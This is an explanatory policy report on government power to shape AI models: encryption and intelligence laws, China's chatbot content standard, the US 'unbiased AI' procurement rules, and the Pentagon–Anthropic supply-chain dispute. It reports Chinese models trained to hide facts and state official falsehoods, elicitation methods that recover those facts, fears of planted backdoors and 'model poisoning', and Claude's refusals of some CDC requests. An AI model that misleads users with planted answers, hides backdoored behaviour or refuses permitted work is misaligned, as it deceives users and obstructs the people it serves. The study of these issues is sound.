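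Technology companies feared that the government would make them weaken encryption for everyone. Parliament therefore banned any notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", but not one that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The ban also covers selective measures that would endanger the security of other people's information.

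It is hard to decide what counts as a class. Software that unlocks one suspect's phone might affect only that phone when the company writes it, but somebody could later steal it or an agency could ask for it again. A company that thinks an order to build something breaks the ban can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess it. Britain's law has no equivalent ban and relies on ministers and judges to weigh the security of the whole system when they decide whether a notice is proportionate.

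### American directives and the All Writs Act

US law gives the government several narrower powers. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, it can direct a communications provider to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The provider must give all necessary "information, facilities, or assistance" and keep the collection secret. It can challenge the directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually meets in secret. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it extended it to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records by letter, without a judge's approval, and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The recipient can make the government justify that gag in court.

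At least one secret American order seems to have changed a product. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had written software in 2015 to comply with a classified order. The software searched all its users' incoming email for a set of characters. Yahoo's security team reportedly found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Yahoo called the report misleading and said that no such scanning existed on its systems.

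The most famous American dispute took place in public. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone one of the attackers had used. The phone might erase itself after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would switch off this protection on that one phone, so the FBI could try every passcode.

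She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialed numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected with the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether investigators could manage without its help. Apple replied that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, that Congress had never authorized such orders, and that making engineers write code they objected to was compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A magistrate in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case the same month. In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether a judge can make a company write new software.

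### Two readings of China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies call on organizations and citizens for the necessary help. The Chinese verb translated here as "call on", *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand". Under another article, people who obstruct intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

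US officials and many Western security specialists read this as an unlimited duty to obey. The text doesn't restrict the duty to particular industries or kinds of help, require a judge's approval, or give companies a court where they can contest a request. On this reading, an agency could tell a Chinese AI company to alter its model as easily as it could ask for a customer's address.

Huawei's Chinese lawyers, however, argued in a 2018 declaration to American regulators that no Chinese law authorized the state to make equipment manufacturers plant backdoors. People who read the law narrowly point out that Chinese statutes often include broad duties to support the state's work, that Article 7 applies only "in accordance with law", and that Article 8 tells agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. They see Article 7 as a general clause and think an agency needs a more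 specific legal power to demand a particular act.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered Huawei's lawyers in 2019 that the wording mattered less than they supposed, because a company would have no realistic way to enforce legal limits against the Communist Party's security apparatus. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that foreign commentators overstate what the law added, because the authorities already had other ways to press companies. There is little practical evidence for either reading, since no publicly known case shows a company contesting an Article 14 request. The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, though Clarke's argument seems more likely to predict how a company would respond to a request.

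### An order to change a model's answers

Suppose the government with the disputed island wants a chatbot to give its version only to people who work at foreign embassies. The company could add a line to the system prompt for certain accounts, or train in a backdoor triggered by the user's identity. No court is known to have ruled on such an order under any of these laws, so the table's judgments about coverage, and the reasons after it, are legal inferences from the laws' wording.

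| Legal power | Does it cover training a model? (inference) | May the company disclose the order? | Who reviews it? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK technical capability notice | Almost certainly not | Only with the Home Secretary's permission | A Judicial Commissioner first; the Home Secretary and then the tribunal if the company objects | No, but it can wait during the Home Secretary's review |
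| UK national security notice | Arguably | Only with the Home Secretary's permission | The same | The same |
| Australian technical capability notice | Possibly | No, with narrow exceptions; up to five years in prison | Two ministers approve it; two assessors if the company asks; courts on legal errors only | No; fines of millions of dollars |
| US Section 702 directive | Almost certainly not | No | The surveillance court, if the company objects | Only if the court sets the directive aside |
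| US All Writs Act order | Probably not | Yes, unless the court seals it | The court that issued it, then appeals courts | Not once its appeals fail |
| China's Articles 7 and 14 | Yes on the broad reading, doubtful on the narrow one | No, if it involves intelligence secrets | No independent body that the law names | Not without risking punishment |

Every duty in the British regulations serves to obtain data, so a technical capability notice could not easily make a company change what its chatbot tells users. A notice might make the company keep users' conversations readable, if the chatbot counts as a telecommunications service, a term whose definition the Home Office calls intentionally broad.

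A national security notice fits better, because the "specified steps" it can require could include training. The Act forbids using such a notice mainly for something that needs a warrant, but changing a model's answer may not need one, unlike reading a message. A company would probably object that propaganda aimed at diplomats has little to do with the communications services in the Home Office's examples, and that the order interferes with freedom of expression. The power also applies only to operators in the United Kingdom, so it would exclude many leading AI developers unless a British subsidiary qualified.

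The wording of Australia's law is surprisingly close to the hypothetical. A notice may require a company to modify "any of the characteristics of a service", and a chatbot's answers are surely a characteristic of the service. The famous ban might not help the company, because it protects encryption, passwords and other forms of electronic protection, and a slanted answer about an island weakens none of them. But the order would have to be reasonable and proportionate, and help an agency with one of its lawful functions, such as safeguarding national security. The law also lets agencies require steps to conceal a covert operation, but those steps can't include false or misleading statements. A company could argue that Parliament didn't mean to let a chatbot make such statements when it had forbidden the company's own staff to make them.

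Section 702 covers collecting intelligence, so it would be a poor basis for an order about what a model tells people. The All Writs Act requires a case already before a court, and a campaign to influence embassies wouldn't provide one. If prosecutors had a case, say against a fraudster who used a chatbot, they might ask a judge to make the company give him false answers. Apple's argument about compelled speech would then be stronger than it was in 2016, since the government would be dictating sentences as well as code.

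Chinese agencies would have the least trouble with the wording, because "support" comes with no list of permitted acts. On the narrow reading, a company could still ask which law authorizes the agency to change what foreign diplomats read, but it isn't clear who would make the agency answer.

A company might also avoid such an order by withdrawing the service from the people concerned, as Apple did. Apple's customers could see that a setting had disappeared and guess why, but embassy staff who got a slanted answer would have no such clue unless they compared it with someone else's. The company's engineers could not legally tell them.

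No such order to an AI developer is publicly known in any of these four countries. This is only weak evidence that none exists. The press learned of Apple's notice within weeks, but the reported order to Yahoo stayed secret for more than a year, and a company that complied quietly might never attract attention. The known attempts to influence AI companies have been open, such as US officials' threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. China doesn't need its intelligence law to control what chatbots tell people at home, because it has published rules for that.

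## China's content rules for domestic chatbots

In July 2023, the Chinese government published its main regulation for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect the next month. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their chatbots from producing content that incites subversion, threatens national security or harms the country's image. As in Apple's case, a government is compelling companies to act, but these rules are public, and Chinese companies discuss fairly openly how they comply.

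An earlier draft of the rules was stricter. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that in April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, wanted developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and answers. No developer could have met that requirement. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. China was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, and the regulator softened the text but kept the ban on political content.

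The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the detailed rules in April 2025 as a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect that November. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, whose own chatbots it covers, helped draft it alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is hard to ignore because, according to its introduction, it supports the registration and testing of chatbots.

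China's content rules for domestic chatbots list 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight, including incitement to subversion, separatism, harm to the "national image", pornography, false information and anything else the law prohibits. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business matters such as copyright, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Tests of the chatbots give the most weight to the first two groups.

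### One model, from data to approval

Suppose a company in Shanghai is building a chatbot, and China claims the disputed island from the earlier example. Before the company collects text from a source, which can be a whole website, it must check a sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company may not use the source. It must check another sample after collection. The company could therefore have to exclude everything from a foreign newspaper that often criticizes the Communist Party, including its sports coverage.

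The company must then filter the data it has kept, using keywords, classifiers and human spot checks. Afterwards, reviewers read at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also check at least a tenth of the data with software, and at least 98% of that must pass. These steps change what the model can learn in pre-training, but data that passes can still contain a lot of forbidden text, since even 2% of trillions of words is a large amount.

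*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft of the standard, cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use banned data and hide it from regulators. Alibaba has openly asked for lighter control of training data and more control of answers.

In post-training, the company must treat safety as one of the main measures of a good answer. The standard suggests testing the model with risky questions and using the results to improve it, or fine-tuning it on example answers that staff have labeled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each safety example. If the company wanted the model to say a particular sentence about the island, its staff would probably add it at this stage.

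The company also maintains a keyword list and three banks of test questions. The last column of the table is inferred from how the standard uses the list and the question banks.

| List or bank | Minimum size | Updates | Pass mark | What it mainly shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | None | Training data and outer filters |
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks | Post-training |
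| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at least 95% | Post-training |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at most 5% | Post-training |

The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company can't reach it by adding a filter to an uncensored model. A system prompt might help somewhat, but the surest method is to train the model itself.

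The rules also limit refusals. The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese politics would fail. If a question about the island appears in the question bank, the model has to answer it, and the official answer is the safest. The rules therefore encourage companies to train their models to give fluent official accounts, which users are less likely to notice than refusals.

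Other duties affect only the outer layers. The company must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It must employ people to monitor answers and keep up with national policy. If the model runs on a phone, the company must also check its output against a keyword list on the device, which can be updated without changing the model's parameters. But if banned content gets through, the Interim Measures require the company to correct the problem by means such as further training, so a filter failure can lead to changes in the model.

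To get approval, the company gives the authorities its labeling rules, keyword list and test questions. According to Bit Wise, companies nearly always run the standard's tests themselves, but the authorities also get access to the model before release and run their own. Provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show that the model refuses at least 97% of the forbidden ones.

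By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps, which only call an approved model, had gone through a lighter registration with local offices. These apps must display the name and registration number of the model they use.

### Whom the rules bind

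The Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Companies must register services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. Publishing a model's parameters for foreigners to download doesn't seem to count as offering a service in China, so the rules as written don't cover it.

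Chinese companies that publish open-weight models usually also run a chatbot in China. A separate, uncensored version for foreigners would cost money and might cause trouble with officials. Because the standard tests the model's original output, much of the required behavior ends up in the parameters. Anyone who downloads them gets that behavior too, but not the keyword filters, which stay on the company's servers.

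Foreign users can read the general policy, but not the keyword lists or the test questions. These models therefore only partly fit Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty, which excludes openly documented preferences. The direction of the slant is public, but the particular answers a company trained into its model are not.

### What the chatbots answer

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, describes the group's tests of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers set their accounts' location to New York and asked in simplified Chinese, then in English, French and Japanese, and found that the language made almost no difference.

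DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen all gave no information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. DeepSeek refused plainly and most often. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes false. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie attributed the reports to hostile forces. When asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave nearly the same reply both times. It praised China's judiciary as independent and didn't name her.

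When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu" appeared. This looks like the work of a filter outside the model, because the model had already begun to write the name. Most of the other answers could have come from the model's parameters, a system prompt or a filter, and someone using the app can't tell which. The testers reported examples rather than rates, so their results don't show how common each kind of answer is.

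Open-weight models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can run them without the company's filters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an auditor can get the truth from a model that hides it. It uses Chinese models, which were not built for this kind of research, whereas most earlier work used models that researchers had trained to keep a secret.

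The researchers had an OpenAI model write 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To check the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from another OpenAI model and had a Google model verify them.

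They then tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The models refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but occasionally answered correctly. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of general honesty unrelated to China, the figure rose to 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

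Simpler methods also worked. In one, the researchers put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive question. In another, they replaced the usual chat format with a document for the model to continue. In the document, a "censored Chinese AI" dodged a question and an "Unbiased AI" was next to reply. The model wrote that reply and included many of the facts. Both methods also worked on much larger models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, whose honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100. No method removed every falsehood.

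The models could also recognize their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as if another model had written it, the Qwen models judged it almost as accurately as an uncensored OpenAI model did. These results suggest that the models did not give false answers simply because they lacked the facts.

The percentages don't show how often Qwen misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions it answered badly. They also preferred questions it sometimes answered truthfully, which made them more likely to find hidden knowledge. American models supplied and graded the facts, so an error they shared could have counted against Qwen. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, has measured censorship in Chinese models with its own questions.

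### How the answers got into the weights

Deliberate post-training explains most of these results well. The standard requires acceptable answers from the model itself and suggests fine-tuning as a way to get them. A model trained this way would keep what it learned in pre-training but avoid it in conversation, which is roughly what Casademunt and colleagues found. Leaving the chat format helped bring the facts out, which fits with censorship tied mainly to the role of a helpful assistant. However, the document also included a request for an unbiased voice, so the format alone may not explain the effect.

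If filters had removed every account of the Tiananmen killings from the training data, honesty training could not have recovered the facts. The smaller Qwen model recovered nearly three quarters of them, so the filters must have let a good deal through. Filtering may still have affected the balance. A model trained on a hundred official accounts for every critical one may give the official version by default, even if it has learned both. Chinese state news is plentiful in web data, so such an imbalance could arise without filtering. The model may never have learned some of the facts it didn't recover, or it may have continued to withhold them.

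A model could also have learned censorship by imitating text that another model wrote, but the study's evidence for this is mixed. Training a Qwen model on ordinary chat questions with their standard answers made it more honest, while training it on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made it less honest. Imitation can apparently pass on some evasiveness even when the subject isn't political. However, when DeepSeek trained Meta's Llama on the output of its R1 model, the resulting model stated far fewer falsehoods than R1 did. The researchers suggest this may be because Llama was uncensored to begin with. DeepSeek's examples may also have included few political questions.

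All three processes could be at work in the same model, and only the developers' training records would show how much each contributed. When Reporters Without Borders asked the companies about their data and moderation, DeepSeek and Baidu didn't answer, and Alibaba replied only in general terms. Answers are planted if a company trained the model to give them to satisfy the regulator, while a slant that came only from lopsided web text is inherited. The published rules are strong evidence that the government wants politically acceptable answers, but they don't prove that anyone chose the wording of a particular falsehood about Xinjiang.

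### Whether the rules ask for more than content control

Nothing in the list of 31 risks would require a model to sabotage work, favor Chinese companies in unrelated tasks or treat foreign users worse. Some provisions conflict with such behavior. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training. Taken literally, this rule would apply even to a backdoor that served the Chinese state. Companies must also work to make answers more accurate and helpful, and the list of risks includes discrimination by nationality.

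Officials could interpret the vaguest items broadly. They decide what "national interest" means, and it might cover an answer about a trade dispute or a Chinese company's safety record. These items concern the content of a model's answers, and none of them calls for hidden flaws in computer code. If a Chinese model did write worse code for certain users, the content rules wouldn't explain it, except perhaps as a side effect of political training. A secret request under the National Intelligence Law could demand more than the published rules do, but those rules offer no evidence of whether officials have made one.

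Chinese regulators once included broader dangers. Bit Wise notes that a February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or write malicious software. The draft standard dropped that passage three months later, and the final list of risks doesn't include those dangers.

### Tighter enforcement and the export rules of 2026

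In 2026, enforcement of the content rules changed more than the rules themselves. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September a national campaign had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. Its targets included false information, impersonation and material harmful to minors. According to the regulator, the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie tightened their review of both training data and answers.

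The larger argument was about whether Chinese companies should keep publishing their best models. In July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Analysts quoted in Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) warned that policy might soon change. Later in July, however, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness".

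Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the same speech included a demand for "security and controllability", and he thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Open releases spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and undercut expensive American models. They also let anyone use a model for cyberattacks, including attacks on China, and Webster considers this a plausible reason for a future clampdown. He doubts that officials worry much about dissidents using open models, because the best ones need costly hardware, the state watches the internet closely, and companies release models with some political restrictions already trained in.

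On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover models that contain restricted technology and run abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simpler licensing and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The strictest part would ban exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

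Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers the day it appeared. DeepSeek and MiniMax did so within about a week (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). A commentary in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of open models, though it wasn't doing so.

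The export proposals, as described so far, concern the loss and misuse of technology, not what an exported model tells foreigners about Taiwan or Tiananmen. But MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models, according to the financial news service Cailian Press in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). This gives officials a chance to ask for changes before release, and foreign users would have no way of knowing if they did.

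## The US government as customer: "unbiased AI" rules and the Anthropic dispute

The United States has no equivalent of China's rules on what chatbots may say, and the First Amendment would probably prevent Congress from passing one. But the federal government buys a lot of AI. In August 2025 its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. Some departments have given such models to their entire staff, according to an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

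A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere. But a company that wants the contract may edit a system prompt, retrain a model or give up a restriction to win it, without an official ordering the change and perhaps before anyone asks.

### Executive Order 14319

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas", and it bars developers from intentionally building partisan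 judgments into the answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The rule for developers in effect bans one kind of planted behavior, a political slant hidden from the user. It doesn't cover a slant that a model picked up from its training data, although the requirement that the model itself be neutral may cover that. The rule's effect depends heavily on who decides what counts as a dogma. The order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A model with the opposite slant would also break the rule as written, but an official with that example in mind might be slower to notice it.

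### What vendors must disclose

Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applied the order to contracts in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. His December 11 memo, known as M-26-04, requires agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model. Agencies should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

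An agency must request four things from every vendor:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report bad answers.

If an agency wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, it can ask about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, any development outside the United States, and training steps that affect accuracy. It can also request the vendor's bias test results, such as those from matched pairs of prompts on political topics, and details of any filters or extra training that a reseller added.

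Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors reveal sensitive technical data such as a model's weights (its parameters). This protects trade secrets but limits what an agency can discover. Lamerton and Roger's auditors rarely found a planted loyalty by questioning alone, and Dillingham and colleagues cite another experiment in which only auditors with the weights and training data found a hidden goal. An agency would mostly learn from the M-26-04 paperwork what a vendor is willing to admit.

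The requirements don't apply to national security systems, such as those for intelligence work and military command, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. They also don't apply to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration, or to models that an agency gets under a free, open-source license. Agencies should still check a free model against the principles, but they may have no vendor to question.

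Agencies should also label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. The label helps an agency cancel a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose the vendor to fraud claims under the False Claims Act, which covers false statements that are material to payment and provides for triple damages.

Unlike China's standard for chatbots, M-26-04 has no question bank or pass mark, so a company can't be sure in advance that its model complies. A cautious company might train the model to avoid anything an official could call a dogma.

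### GSA's draft contract clause

GSA proposed much broader terms. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to the Schedules program, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy from many companies. According to *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden the vendor's own safety policies.

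Contractors would also have been responsible for their suppliers' compliance. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier follows every provision, although its only agreement with that supplier is a click-through form it can't negotiate. Unless the supplier changed its product for everyone, the company might have to stop selling to the government.

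GSA released the draft on March 6, 2026, through a routine update to the program instead of ordinary rulemaking, which left companies very little time to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Companies still objected, and the second draft, published on June 17, drops the sweeping license. It also replaces a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models, protects trade secrets, and gives a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that GSA attributed the revisions to the comments it had received. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed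 Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

While GSA was drafting its license, the Defense Department was demanding nearly the same thing from Anthropic. The fullest account of that dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

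US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

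That fall the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

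Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and would cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

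The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. It is less clear that he could use it to make a company redesign a product, and in this case he might not have needed to. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so forcing the company to drop them would not by itself have changed the model's parameters. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow certain values, so Claude might have kept refusing some tasks after the contract allowed them. The government would then have had to demand retraining, much as the FBI once demanded that Apple write new software to unlock an iPhone.

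Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if that activity was unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

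### What the government feared Anthropic would plant

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that a hostile company could disable the model or change its behavior during a war. He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The government was thus claiming that an American developer was likely to plant behaviors against it.

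The claim about wartime interference did not last, because once Anthropic has delivered a model to the department's systems, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before use. The government then told Lin that its real concern was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into the next version.

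This is technically possible, because the tests compare a model's answers to realistic prompts with baselines and can miss a backdoor. But any AI vendor could do the same. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, and relied instead on a loss of trust.

The evidence for that distrust was thin. The government pointed to Anthropic's statements in the press and to a question one of its executives asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The refusals showed that a vendor's ordinary safety training can interfere with an agency's work, but nothing suggested that Anthropic had meant to obstruct the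 CDC. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two laws

The department used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read this as covering secret acts, and held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had skipped required procedures and violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. Lin stressed that the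 department could still buy its AI from someone else.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

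On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and saw no evidence of malice (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

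A military customer has some reason to expect refusals from a vendor that publicly rejects certain uses and decides how its model is trained. But the majority's reasoning would be hard to confine to Anthropic, because every leading model is a black box and every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its October 13 petition for a rehearing. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

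For now, the Pentagon may still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott and Trump's order to other agencies. The Washington case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products, and in April the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its newer model, Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites.

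### A separate government model, or one for everyone

A developer can accept a government's terms without changing the model that everyone else uses. Anthropic already had two product lines. Commercial Claude has safeguards that watch for harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which records risk scores that Anthropic can't see and doesn't affect the model's behavior. The CDC ran into refusals because it was using the commercial product, and Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to make the model suitable for public health work. Anthropic adapted its products for government customers openly, and the changes concerned what the model would help experts do, not its politics.

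Proving that a developer changed its general model to satisfy Executive Order 14319 would require evidence such as training examples, internal messages or a system prompt rewritten during contract talks. The Anthropic dispute doesn't provide that evidence because it was about permitted uses. Researchers could compare a model's political answers before and after the order, but developers replace their models so often, and for so many reasons, that a shift would be hard to attribute to the order.

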